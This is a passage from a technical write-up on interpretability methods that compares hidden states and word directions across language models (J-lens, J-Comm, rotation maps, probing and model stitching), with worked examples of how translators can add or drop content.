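Here the rows of $B^R$ are the receiver's 32 J-lens vectors, $c$ contains the values from the source, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The method rescales $d$ and adds it to the receiver's hidden state.

Summing the 32 vectors, each weighted by its value, would be simpler, but it would count the parts they share more than once. Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and about (0.71, 0.71), and the source values are 1 and 0.71. The vector (1, 0) gives exactly these values. The weighted sum would be about (1.5, 0.5), which gives 1.5 for "cat" and 1.41 for "dog", reducing the lead of "cat" from 0.29 to 0.09.

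This construction resembles the reversed relative representation, except that J-Comm uses word directions as anchors and chooses new ones for each state. Because it uses only 32 anchors, it loses any part of the source state outside their span.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B helped Qwen3-4B with maths, science, medicine, programming and a simulated household task. The larger model reasoned without writing text by feeding mixtures of word embeddings back into itself. The smaller model received up to 400 of these mixtures, rebuilt from its own embeddings. Wang and colleagues compared this setup with one that also included the J-lens message. All scores are averages over three runs.

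| Benchmark | Mixtures only | With J-lens message |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 92.12% | 94.54% |
| MATH500 | 93.60% | 94.80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.49% | 54.55% |
| MedQA | 78.40% | 80.52% |
| MBPP+ | 73.54% | 76.72% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.78% | 73.33% |
| ALFWorld | 59.70% | 62.93% |

The score rose on every benchmark, but some gains were very small. On AIME, a set of 60 competition maths problems, the gain was a third of a problem per run. The researchers also used AIME to compare three receiver layers for the message. The scores ranged from 71.67% to 73.33%, but the best layer's score had a standard deviation of 1.67 points between runs, so this test can't show that one layer is better than the others.

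A test between model families gives more direct evidence about the content of the message. Qwen3-8B sent messages to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On average, Llama answered 75 questions correctly with the J-lens message, 71 without it, and 69 with a J-lens message from a different question. This order is consistent with the words carrying useful information, but a difference of four to six questions is small, and the test used only one benchmark.

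One medical question described a chromosome abnormality and asked which protein it would affect. The message from this question contained "apoptosis", a term for programmed cell death, at 68 of 400 positions, although neither the question nor the answer choices mentioned it. A message from another medical question contained the word at only two positions. "Apoptosis" was relevant to the solution, but the receiver also answered correctly without the message and with the wrong message.

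In the other example, the receiver had to count the ways to seat eight people at a square table. The message included "permutations", "factorial" and "rotations". The receiver answered correctly after 6,018 tokens with this message, but reached its limit of 8,192 tokens before answering when it had no message or one from another problem. This is better evidence that the message helped, but it is one selected case.

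J-Comm tests whether J-lens readings help another model answer questions, not whether they fully or correctly describe the source state. It also does not compare the two models' layers on the same prompt. Because J-Comm depends on the source's own lens, it would pass on meaningless symbols if that lens returned them. A translated reading would not use the source's lens, so it could in principle still recover the content.

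## Translating word directions instead of hidden states

J-Comm connects two models through token names, using 32 tokens for each state. Murphy and Brostow use the same connection to fit one map for a whole layer. For each of thousands of shared words, they take the J-lens vector, which is the direction that most raises the word's score on average. They then look for a rotation that turns one model's vectors into the other's. They don't need to match token positions, because they pair the vector for "elephant" in one model with the vector for "elephant" in the other.

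This rotation applies to word directions, but a lens takes hidden states as input. Hidden states and word directions change differently when a model's coordinates change, so a map that works for one may fail for the other.

### How similarly models arrange their words

Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow checked whether models place words in similar positions relative to one another. For each model and layer, they subtracted the average word vector $\bar v$ and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of words:

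$$K(s,t)=\cos(v_s-\bar v,\;v_t-\bar v).$$

Rotating a model's vectors leaves this table unchanged. The tables of two models were then compared using a corrected form of CKA that averages 0 for unrelated vectors.

The comparison covers 23 base language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It uses 1,456 words, and the scores are averages over 207 pairs of models from different families. "Late layers" here means 87% of each model's depth.

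| Vectors compared | CKA |
|---|---:|
| J-lens vectors, first block | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors, late layers | 0.78 |
| Late layers, after removing the effect of word co-occurrence | 0.72 |
| Late layers, after removing the effect of the unembedding vectors | 0.54 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors with re-initialized blocks | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors with shuffled words | 0.002 |

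The unembedding vectors are an important baseline because each J-lens vector starts as one of them. Every layer adds to its input, so much of the original vector passes through even untrained layers. The score is therefore still 0.57 when the blocks have random weights and only the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the final normalization keep their trained weights. Training the blocks raises the score by 0.21.

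At the first block, the J-lens vectors are less alike than the unembedding vectors they came from. The method therefore finds extra agreement only in later layers, which fits the J-lens's weak results in early ones. Agreement also rises with model size, but mostly below about 1 billion parameters.

Word directions are not clearly more alike across models than hidden states are. Murphy and Brostow built the same kind of table from each word's average hidden state at the end of text snippets that finish with that word. The table's late-layer score was 0.76, and it rose to 0.88 when they limited the most extreme values.

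### Carrying a word into another model

The angles between J-lens vectors predict what happens when someone adds one of them to a model's states. Let $\hat v_s$ be the vector for word $s$, scaled to length 1. Adding it with strength $\alpha$ changes the score of another word $t$ by approximately

$$\Delta z_{st}\approx\frac{\alpha r}{\sigma}\,v_t^\top\hat v_s,$$

where $r$ is the typical length of a state and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalization divides. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.9, 0.4) for "puppy" and (0, 1) for "carburetor". A push towards "dog" then also raises "puppy", by 0.9 times as much, and leaves "carburetor" where it was. Within single models, these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured side effects, compared with at most 0.04 for shuffled words.

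A good translator should reproduce a vector's side effects as well as its main effect. To test this, Murphy and Brostow formed 56 source-receiver pairs of models from different families, using 17 of the models. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them, so fitting on "elephants" could not help with "elephant". They added each rotated vector to the receiver's states and recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and they did the same with the receiver's own vector for the same word.

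Some words rise after almost any push, which would make unrelated vectors look similar. The researchers therefore subtracted the average change for each push and for each affected word before correlating the two sets of side effects. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Map | Middle layers (53% of depth) | Late layers (87%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rotation between J-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression between J-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
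| Ridge regression between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0.00 or less | 0.00 or less |

The rotation reached about 92% of the ridge map's correlation at both depths. The unembedding row is not exactly comparable because its reference is the receiver's unembedding vector instead of its J-lens vector. In a separate test at 20–33% depth, the unembedding map fell to 0.44–0.48, while a linear map between J-lens vectors stayed at 0.85–0.86.

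In middle layers, the intended word rose to first among 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases with the rotation, 91.7% with ridge regression and 98.2% with the receiver's own vector. But the added vector was large, as long as the typical distance between a state and the average state, so these success rates are not evidence that the map preserves small differences within an ordinary state.

In text, plain hidden states did about as well as word directions or better. Maps fitted on each word's average hidden state scored 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with ridge regression. In another test, which used no map, the researchers added each model's own vector for a word to that model and compared the side effects between model families. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.51 for J-lens vectors and 0.62 to 0.68 for average hidden states. (The paper's main text gives 0.44 to 0.45 for the J-lens vectors, and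 the supplement gives the wider range.) The rotation can therefore carry a direction well into a receiving model even if that model responds to its own version of the word somewhat differently from the source model. For text, the main reasons to translate word directions are convenience and their direct link to the output.

The rotations also worked between language and vision models, but less completely. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, adding a rotated "elephant" minus "dog" vector to a photo of a dog could make the model report an elephant. These edits succeeded in 87% of tests, versus 99% with Qwen3-VL's own vectors. Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so a harder test used image classifiers that had learned 1,000 numbered categories without seeing any words. Language-model vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and classifier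 vectors had 20% of the effect of the language models' own. About two thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was a general kind of object.

### Why states and word directions need different maps

Suppose a researcher changes the coordinates of one layer by multiplying every state $h$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and adjusts the later layers to undo the change. The model still computes the same thing, so the score that the J-lens gives each word, $v^\top h$, has to stay the same. If $v'$ is the word's new direction, then for every state

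$$(v')^\top Mh=v^\top h.$$

This requires $M^\top v'=v$, which gives

$$v'=(M^{-1})^\top v.$$

The matrix on the right is the inverse transpose of $M$. States change by $M$, and word directions change by its inverse transpose.

For example, let the direction for "Paris" be (1, 0), the direction for "London" (0, 1), and the state (2, 3). "Paris" scores 2 and "London" scores 3. Let $M$ double the first coordinate, which turns the state into (4, 3). The inverse transpose halves the first coordinate of each word direction, so "Paris" becomes (0.5, 0), "London" stays at (0, 1), and the scores are still 2 and 3. Applying $M$ to the word directions instead would turn "Paris" into (2, 0) and raise its score to 8, above the 3 for "London".

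One map serves both purposes only when the inverse transpose equals $M$ apart from a scaling factor $k$. Multiplying both sides of $(M^{-1})^\top=kM$ by $M^\top$ gives

$$I=k\,M^\top M,$$

which holds exactly when $M$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a uniform change of scale. The factor changes how sharp the probabilities are but leaves the order of the words alone.

Murphy and Brostow derive the rule for a change of coordinates inside one model. For two separately trained models, the rule predicts that if a rotation $R$ turns the source model's word directions into the receiver's, the same $R$ should also translate the source's hidden states. A ridge map between word directions would not have this property, and its inverse transpose could also translate states poorly, because inverting the map would stretch the directions that ridge regression has shrunk.

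### From rotated words to a translated reading

Words do not supply everything a state translator needs. Murphy and Brostow subtract the average vector of each model's fitting words before fitting the rotation, so the map includes no information about the models' average states. A researcher would have to measure these on ordinary text, along with a scaling factor $\kappa$ for the difference in typical length. With $A$ as the source and $B$ as the receiver, the translated state would be

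$$z=\bar h^B+\kappa R\,(h^A-\bar h^A).$$

B's J-lens would then score each word with the dot product $(v_w^B)^\top z$. The part that comes from the source state is

$$\kappa\,(v_w^B)^\top R\,(h^A-\bar h^A)=\kappa\,(R^\top v_w^B)^\top(h^A-\bar h^A).$$

If the rotation fits perfectly, $R^\top v_w^B$ is A's own direction for the word, up to scale and a constant vector that affects every word's score equally. The translated reading would then match A's own J-lens reading, except that it uses B's average state instead of A's and so includes B's usual bias toward certain words.

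This limits what such a translator could add. If A's J-lens works badly at some layer, a rotation fitted on its vectors would have the same problem. The translated state could still be compared directly with B's states or used with other tools built for B. The rotation could also help check an ordinary translator, since the two are fitted on different data and should agree if a rotation connects the models.

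J-Comm rebuilds a state by the same rule, without assuming a rotation. If a matrix $W$ turns A's word directions into B's, and the message contains enough words, the rebuilt vector is the inverse transpose of $W$ applied to the source state. With only 32 words, J-Comm recovers part of this vector. It also scales every direction to length 1, which changes the result somewhat.

The main tests in Murphy and Brostow's paper all add vectors to a receiver. No experiment in the paper applies the word rotation to a source state and reads the result, though two tests in the supplement come closer to doing this.

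The first test compares readings statistically. Murphy and Brostow calculated how the scores of each pair of words vary together over real hidden states. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, this is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_s^\top h,\,v_t^\top h)=v_s^\top\Sigma v_t.$$

Any change of coordinates leaves this number the same, so the models can be compared without a rotation or any other map. After the covariances were converted to similarities, the CKA between families in late layers was 0.91. It fell to 0.58 when the identity matrix replaced the trained Jacobians. This suggests that pairs of words whose J-lens scores rise and fall together in one model tend to do so in another. But the test used different passages for each model, and two models could share this overall pattern while giving different words for the same prompt.

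In the second test, the researchers extracted directions for seven personality traits from the average hidden states of instruction-tuned models as they wrote replies. They translated each direction to another model with a rotation fitted on the average hidden states of 6,000 words, excluding words for the traits. The translated directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions (95% interval 38 to 78%). So a rotation learned from isolated words can transfer something more complex, but this rotation was fitted between hidden states rather than word directions, and the test again changed the receiving model's output.

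A simple, direct test would be to fit one rotation on word directions and another on paired states, apply both to the same source states, and compare the words that the receiver's J-lens returns.

### Why the angles are not arbitrary

Comparing word directions assumes that the angles between them are meaningful. If a model could stretch its residual stream in one direction and undo the stretch in the next layer, the angles would change without affecting the model's behaviour. Any agreement between two models' angles would then depend on which of many equivalent versions of each model training happened to produce.

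Murphy and Brostow prove that normalization rules this out. RMS normalization rescales each state to a fixed length before a layer processes it. If that length is 1, the stretch that doubles the first coordinate doesn't change the normalized form of (1, 0) or (0, 1). A linear step that undoes the stretch would therefore have to leave both states unchanged, and so every other state too. But the stretch changes the normalized form of (1, 1) from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45), which no linear step can correct while leaving the other two unchanged.

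The general proof follows the same idea. Let $n(h)=\sqrt d\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ be the normalization for a model of width $d$, with its learned multipliers moved into the next linear step. Suppose some matrix $T$ could account for the change of coordinates, so that $n(Mh)=T\,n(h)$ for every nonzero state. Rearranging gives

$$M^{-1}Th=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert Mh\rVert}\,h.$$

The matrix $M^{-1}T$ therefore only rescales each vector. A linear map that only rescales each vector must use the same factor for all of them, so $\lVert h\rVert/\lVert Mh\rVert$ is constant. $M$ then changes all lengths by the same factor, which makes it a rotation up to scale. Layer normalization also permits a shift of all coordinates by the same amount, but J-lens vectors are at right angles to that shift, so the angles between them don't change.

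The proof concerns changes that preserve a model's behaviour exactly for every possible state. Real states occupy only part of the space, so some stretching might still have little effect on a model's output. The proof also explains only why each individual model has definite angles, and two separately trained models could have different ones.

As with kernels, a rotation connects two models' centred word directions if and only if the dot products within one model match those within the other up to one common factor. Real models meet this condition only partly. On a scale where 1 means an exact rotation, the fit between language models in late layers was 0.77, compared with 0.40 when the words were shuffled.

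Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains the rest, because models that recover the same relations among concepts should have matching dot products. The conjecture does not yet explain why training would produce this match, and they leave testing it to future work.

Murphy and Brostow tried to isolate the role of normalization by training small image classifiers, some with layer normalization and others with Dynamic Tanh, a replacement that squashes each coordinate separately. Removing normalization did not worsen the rotation's performance relative to ridge regression. However, Dynamic Tanh also permits only a limited set of coordinate changes, all rotations or reflections up to scale, so the result can't separate the effect of normalization from other causes.

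### Poor reconstruction and good transfer

Rotations can explain little of the variance in hidden states and still give good results with word directions, because steering uses only the direction of the translated vector. The researchers set its length separately, and any remaining difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation of side effects.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* shows how much the choice of measure matters, because it evaluates several maps on the same hidden states. The researchers fitted the maps between single-language models, using about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair. They averaged the hidden states in each sentence, giving later tokens more weight. To test retrieval, they mapped a sentence's average into the other model and checked whether the closest sentence average there, by cosine similarity, belonged to its translation.

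| Map | Mean squared error | Correct sentence retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Affine map | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |
| No translation | 2.258 | 0.2% |

The affine map had a much lower error than the rotation but found the right sentence less often. The researchers suggest that it lowers the error by rescaling some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on. It also did worse when they inserted translated states to change a model's answer about a country's capital.

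Rotations can score well on explained variance when the two models share an architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separately trained models of the same architecture, up to the size of Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders moved directly from one Pythia model to another gave negative explained variance, but a rotation raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. Even then, the features' activation patterns matched only partly, with scores of 0.25 to 0.44. Rotations score much lower between families, which probably reflects some real differences in stretching as well as the strictness of the measure.

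Murphy and Brostow's results point to the same kind of difference. They rescaled each model's word vectors so that they varied about equally in every direction, fitted a rotation, and restored the receiver's original spread. With $C_A$ and $C_B$ as smoothed covariance matrices of the two sets of word vectors, the map is

$$W=C_B^{1/2}\,R\,C_A^{-1/2}.$$

This raised the side-effect correlation from 0.78 to 0.84 in middle layers and from 0.72 to 0.77 in late layers, almost as high as ridge regression's. So most of the rotation's disadvantage came from differences in how widely each model's vectors spread along its own directions.

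The improved map is no longer a rotation, so it can't serve directly as a state translator. For models of equal width, its inverse transpose is

$$(W^{-1})^\top=C_B^{-1/2}\,R\,C_A^{1/2},$$

which stretches where $W$ shrinks and shrinks where $W$ stretches. The better a researcher makes the word map in this way, the more it matters to use the correct version for states.

Extreme coordinates may also make hidden states harder to rotate accurately, because such coordinates dominate a squared-error fit. In late layers, Murphy and Brostow found coordinates with unusually large variance in the hidden states of 7 of the 17 language models, but in the J-lens vectors of only 2, both from the Gemma-3 family.

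### Single words and averages

The main tests use base models and single-token words, with no names or phrases. The test with personality traits suggests that a rotation fitted on these words may also translate a state that represents a longer phrase, but its accuracy for such content is unknown.

The J-lens vectors are also averages of first-order effects over ordinary text, so they describe what a direction usually does. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process familiar words differently. The vectors could be misleading for such a prompt even if the rotation between the models were exact.

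Ostrow and colleagues also prove that the directions favoured by the J-lens may account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variation in hidden states. A rotation that matches two models closely along these directions could therefore still misplace a large part of each state. That part might have little effect on a J-lens reading, but it would matter for reconstructing the whole state or letting the receiver continue its computation from it.

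## Telling what the source model represents from what the translator adds

A word in a translated reading can come from the source state, the translator or the receiver's lens. A translator that fits badly is the smaller problem, because its errors show up on new text. One that fits well can still produce a word that the source never computed, because least squares finds the best linear estimate of the receiver's state from the source's state, and that estimate can rely on mere correlations.

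### A word the source never computed

Suppose two models read messages to an online shop. Let $x$ be 1 if the message asks for a refund and −1 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be 1 if the customer is angry and −1 if calm. Each variable takes its two values equally often, and $x$ and $y$ agree in 90% of ordinary messages. The source model stores only $x$, while the receiver stores both $x$ and $y$.

The translator has to predict both of the receiver's numbers from $x$. It can copy $x$ exactly. For $y$, the best slope is the average of $xy$, since $x^2$ is always 1:

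$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8.$$

The fitted translator therefore turns $x$ into $(x,\,0.8x)$.

Suppose the receiver's lens has the row (0, 1) for "angry" and (0, −1) for "calm", ignoring normalization. Every refund request has the translated state (1, 0.8), which gives a reading of 83% "angry". This includes polite requests, for which the receiver's own state is (1, −1) and its own reading is only 12% "angry". The translated reading contains an emotion that the source model did not compute.

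A good fit does not rule out this error. On ordinary messages, the translator has an $R^2$ of 0.82, higher than any score in the Hugging Face repository's comparison of six model families. The error appears only on test messages balanced so that $x$ and $y$ agree half the time. On those messages, the reading is right about anger in half the cases, no better than chance, and $R^2$ falls to 0.18.

The reading has some basis, because knowing that a customer wants a refund helps in guessing the customer's mood. But a researcher who sees "angry" will usually conclude that the source model distinguishes angry customers from calm ones, which is false here.

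A Procrustes rotation still adds anger to every refund request. If we pad the source state with a zero, the best rotation turns $x$ into about $(0.78x,\,0.62x)$. This also weakens the refund signal, because rotations preserve length.

### Content that disappears

The translator can also make the opposite error and drop content that only the source has. Suppose the source also stores $z$, which is 1 if the message is about shoes and −1 otherwise, and that $z$ is unrelated to refunds and anger. Nothing in the receiver's state varies with $z$, so the best weight for it is 0. The translator turns $(x,z)$ into $(x,\,0.8x)$, so the reading is the same whether or not the message is about shoes, even if the receiver's vocabulary contains the word "shoes".

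If the extra content is related to something in the receiver, it can appear in the reading as that related thing. For example, if $z$ had also recorded whether the message was in capital letters, which often goes with anger, the translator would have used this to predict anger. The reading would then show "angry" more strongly for messages in capitals, and it would not reveal that the source had stored only the capitalization.

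The translator adds content that the receiver usually has and removes content that the receiver lacks. Both errors make the source look more like the receiver than it is, so a layer-by-layer comparison based on translated readings is biased towards finding that the two models agree.

### The pulled-back lens as a probe

The pulled-back lens, which moves the receiver's word rows into the source's coordinates, shows why this happens for every word. Let $h^A_i$ and $h^B_i$ be paired states with their averages subtracted, and let $u$ be the receiver's row for one word. Without normalization, the receiver's own score for that word is $u^\top h^B_i$. A researcher could train a probe $g$ to predict this score from the source state:

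$$\min_g\ \sum_i\big(g^\top h^A_i-u^\top h^B_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

If $W$ is the ridge translator with the same penalty $\lambda$, the solution is

$$g=W^\top u,$$

which is exactly the pulled-back row for the word. The pulled-back lens is therefore a set of linear probes on the source, one for each word, trained on the receiver's scores instead of human labels. Fitting one matrix for the whole state offers no protection, because each row is the same as if the researcher had trained it separately.

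Chen and colleagues used the same relation to transfer probes from the smaller model to the larger one. A probe direction $w$ in the smaller model becomes $wP_\downarrow^\top$ in the larger one, where $P_\downarrow$ is the matrix that translates larger-model states down. They transferred steering vectors with the other matrix, which translates smaller-model states up. The directions used to read a property and to change it are therefore translated by different matrices and may differ.

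The pulled-back lens is a set of probes, so the standard objection to probes applies to it. A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the model represents the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task in which each word gets a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. It defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

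Later papers dispute how to read such a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's random label never depends on context, while its real label can, since "love" may be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high control score also reflects something about the state, because a probe can look up a word's random label only if the state identifies the word.

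Selectivity would not expose the false reading in the shop example, because control tasks detect probes that memorize, and this probe has learned a real regularity in the text. A probe for anger is right in 90% of ordinary messages, and a probe for random labels would be right in about 50%. The resulting selectivity of 40 points comes entirely from the correlation between anger and refunds, so it does not show that the source represents anger.

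### Stitching networks that hold different information

The same problem arises in research on stitching image classifiers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a single trainable layer. For two networks with the same design but different random starting weights, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points, wherever they made the connection. They take this as evidence that good networks learn similar representations.

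Bansal and colleagues also anticipated the objection that the connecting layer might itself compute the features the receiving network uses. Their connecting layer is linear and treats each image location separately. Letting it combine up to 9 × 9 neighbouring locations made little difference to the error, so the connection did not succeed because of extra capacity. They also stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The error was high when they replaced many layers but low when they replaced only the first few. They conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and CKA results support this. Alternatively, the receiver's many remaining layers may still be able to recover enough information from a random mixture of the image.

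They also give a reason to prefer stitching to CKA. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a network's states would lower its CKA with another network without changing anything of substance, whereas a connecting layer can give those coordinates zero weight.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether successful stitching means two networks hold the same information. They trained some networks to recognize only the digit, and others only the colour, in images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They then trained the connecting layer on images in which each digit always had the same colour. Networks that had learned only colour could be stitched successfully into a receiver that had learned only digits at every connection point, and the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

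A colour network might still have passed on some trace of the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits, and a receiver trained on grey digits. The receiver alone classified 99.0% of its digits correctly. The stitched network assigned 100% of the colours to the matching digit class at every connection point. Random noise also worked when it formed ten separate clusters, one for each class.

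They repeated the test with larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The "stylized" networks were trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, so they relied more on shape. The birdsong network classified recordings of ten bird species, and its connecting layer had to assign each of ten kinds of photograph to one species. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses when the connection is placed before each listed part of the receiver.

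| Source and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its usual task, except for the Stylized network, whose baseline is its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Each result comes from a single run. The last row shows that some combinations fail, possibly because the Stylized network performs poorly even on its own task.

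Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked because the source states already formed separate clusters, which a simple map can assign to any set of classes. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap. They even stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8. Stitching worked best in later layers, where the clusters are presumably more distinct.

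These results show a limit of the untrained-network control. The late states of an untrained network don't form clear clusters, so the stitch fails and the method appears sound. But the stitch succeeds on clustered noise, which contains no more information about photographs than the untrained network does. The control can therefore rule out a connecting layer that makes any input work, but not one that relabels whatever clusters the input contains.

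Bansal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues asked partly different questions. Stitching can show that a receiver is able to use a representation, even when the representation contains different information. A translated reading depends on the stronger claim that the word describes the source state.

Successful stitching doesn't show that two layers are at the same stage of processing either. *Model Stitching*, by Hernandez and colleagues, reports unexpectedly high accuracy when stitching between layers of small image networks. According to Smith and colleagues, this included stitching from late layers to much earlier ones.

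Researchers fit most translators for language models to the receiver's states, while Bansal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues trained their stitches to give correct labels. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls training on the output potentially too forgiving, because the connecting layer can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions, and matching the states potentially too strict, because the match also counts directions that later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching the receiver's internal states in all layers from the connection up to the one before the output.

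Matching states would not have prevented the confusion between colour and digit. If every 7 is on a green background, the case is like the shop example but with a correlation of 1. Green predicts the receiver's average state for a 7, so a least-squares translator would return that average, and the receiver would decode it as a 7.

### Replacing the source

The simplest controls replace the source with something that lacks the content in question and check whether the reading gets worse.

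A randomly initialized source model shows how much of the result does not depend on the source's training. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using such a network to measure the "unwanted learning" in a stitch. If a researcher re-initializes a language model's layers but keeps its trained embeddings, information from the current token's trained embedding still reaches the translator. When Murphy and Brostow re-initialized the layers of image classifiers in one of their steering tests, the effect fell from 6.39 to 1.81 nats, so more than a quarter of it did not depend on trained layers.

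A baseline that uses only the current token detects a narrower error, in which the translator passes on that token and nothing about its context. To detect overfitting, the researcher fits the translator to shuffled pairs, which combine source and receiver states from unrelated positions. Any remaining success must come from chance or from words the receiver tends to predict whatever the input. Shuffling only among positions with the same current token would be stricter, because only the context would be mismatched.

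The score of a shuffled run varies by chance, so one run is not enough. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probe scores with two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions. The controls' scores differed more in spread than in average, so the paper measures each result against the spread of its control. Repeating the shuffled fit many times would allow the same comparison for a translator.

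Murphy and Brostow used another replacement to test whether the source model is necessary. They replaced its vectors with GloVe word vectors, which are computed from how often words occur near each other, without a language model. They fitted rotations from GloVe into Qwen3-VL-2B and tried to change which object the model identified in a photo. This worked in 51% of tests, compared with 74% for language-model vectors limited to the same 300 dimensions and 87% without the limit. In the image generator SDXL, the figures were 43% for GloVe and 55% for language-model vectors. Word statistics alone can therefore produce much of what looks like transfer from a language model. A translated reading should also outperform this kind of baseline.

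### Changing the text

Researchers can test whether the translator has learned a general relation between the models or a list of matching words by leaving some words out of the fitting data. Murphy and Brostow did this with their word maps, and for image classifiers they also left out closely related categories. For a translator between hidden states, the researcher would remove every text containing "Paris" from the fitting data, then check whether the reading can still show "Paris". Removing those texts would also weaken associations with the word, but related words such as "French" could preserve them.

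A reading can also be right about the general kind of thing but wrong about which one it is. In the image classifiers, the category-specific part of a language-model vector's effect favoured the correct category over all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A control list for "Paris" should therefore include other French cities and other capitals as well as random words.

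Testing the translator on new kinds of text detects constant errors and dependence on the fitting data. It may also reveal a false association if that association happens to be weaker in the new text. But many associations hold in nearly all text, so this test can miss them.

The direct way to test for added content is to use data that break a known correlation. In the shop example, the researcher would write polite refund requests and angry messages about other subjects until $x$ and $y$ agree only half the time. These balanced messages can also distinguish two sources that give the same results on ordinary messages. Suppose that, unlike the source that stores only refunds, another source has no record of refunds but holds a rough estimate of anger that is wrong in 10% of messages. Both translators would use a slope of 0.8 for anger, and both readings would be right in 90% of ordinary cases.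 On the balanced messages, the accuracy of the refund-only source's reading would drop to 50%, while the other's would stay at 90% if its errors don't depend on refunds. With 100 balanced messages, a score between about 40 and 60 is consistent with guessing.

Cases where $x$ and $y$ disagree are the most informative, because a source that stores only $x$ gives the wrong mood in all of them. For facts, a researcher could use a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, and check whether the reading gives Lyon or Paris. This test requires the source model to answer according to the story, which the researcher can check from its output.

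Pairs of messages that differ only in tone make the test even sharper. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes Smith and colleagues' results to the fact that standard stitching ignores the input changes that leave a model's states unaffected. If the source model's state is the same for a polite and an angry refund request, no translator can make the reading reflect the difference.

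Balanced data can also prevent the error. If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated in the fitting data, the best slope for $y$ is 0, and the translator returns $(x,0)$, which favors neither "angry" nor "calm". But researchers can only remove the correlations they know about, and ordinary language contains too many to remove them all.

### Limiting and reversing the translator

Limiting a translator's capacity prevents it from computing new combinations, such as the product of two source features, but it can still learn linear associations, as the least-squares map and the rotation in the shop example both show. Even a very simple connecting layer may do more than change coordinates, since accuracy went up when Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself.

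A round trip to the receiver and back detects lost content but not added content. If the source stores only $x$, the translator sends it to $(x,\,0.8x)$ and the return map keeps the first number, so $x$ comes back unchanged even though the anger reading, $0.8x$, is false. If the source stores $(x,z)$, it comes back as $(x,0)$, which reveals the loss of $z$, the shoes.

Training the maps to survive the round trip weakens this test and can create a new error. Chen and colleagues' loss includes such a penalty. If their loss is applied to the source with $(x,z)$, at the strength they chose, every translator that ignores $z$ has a higher total loss than one that sends the state to about

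$$(x,\;0.8x+0.58z).$$

The return map can then recover part of $z$ from the second number. But the receiver's lens reads that number as anger, so it would assign "angry" 94% for a refund request about shoes and 61% for any other refund request. The translator has stored the information about shoes where the lens reads anger. Real receivers have many more dimensions, and the translator may find directions that affect the lens less, so this calculation shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate its likely size.

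### Changing the source state

Interventions in the source test whether the model uses the content named in the reading, but a change in output is not enough to confirm the reading. One such intervention moves the source state along the pulled-back row for a word and runs the source's remaining layers. In the shop example, the row for "angry" points along $x$, so moving along it turns an ordinary message into a refund request. The source's output will probably change even though the reading "angry" is wrong.

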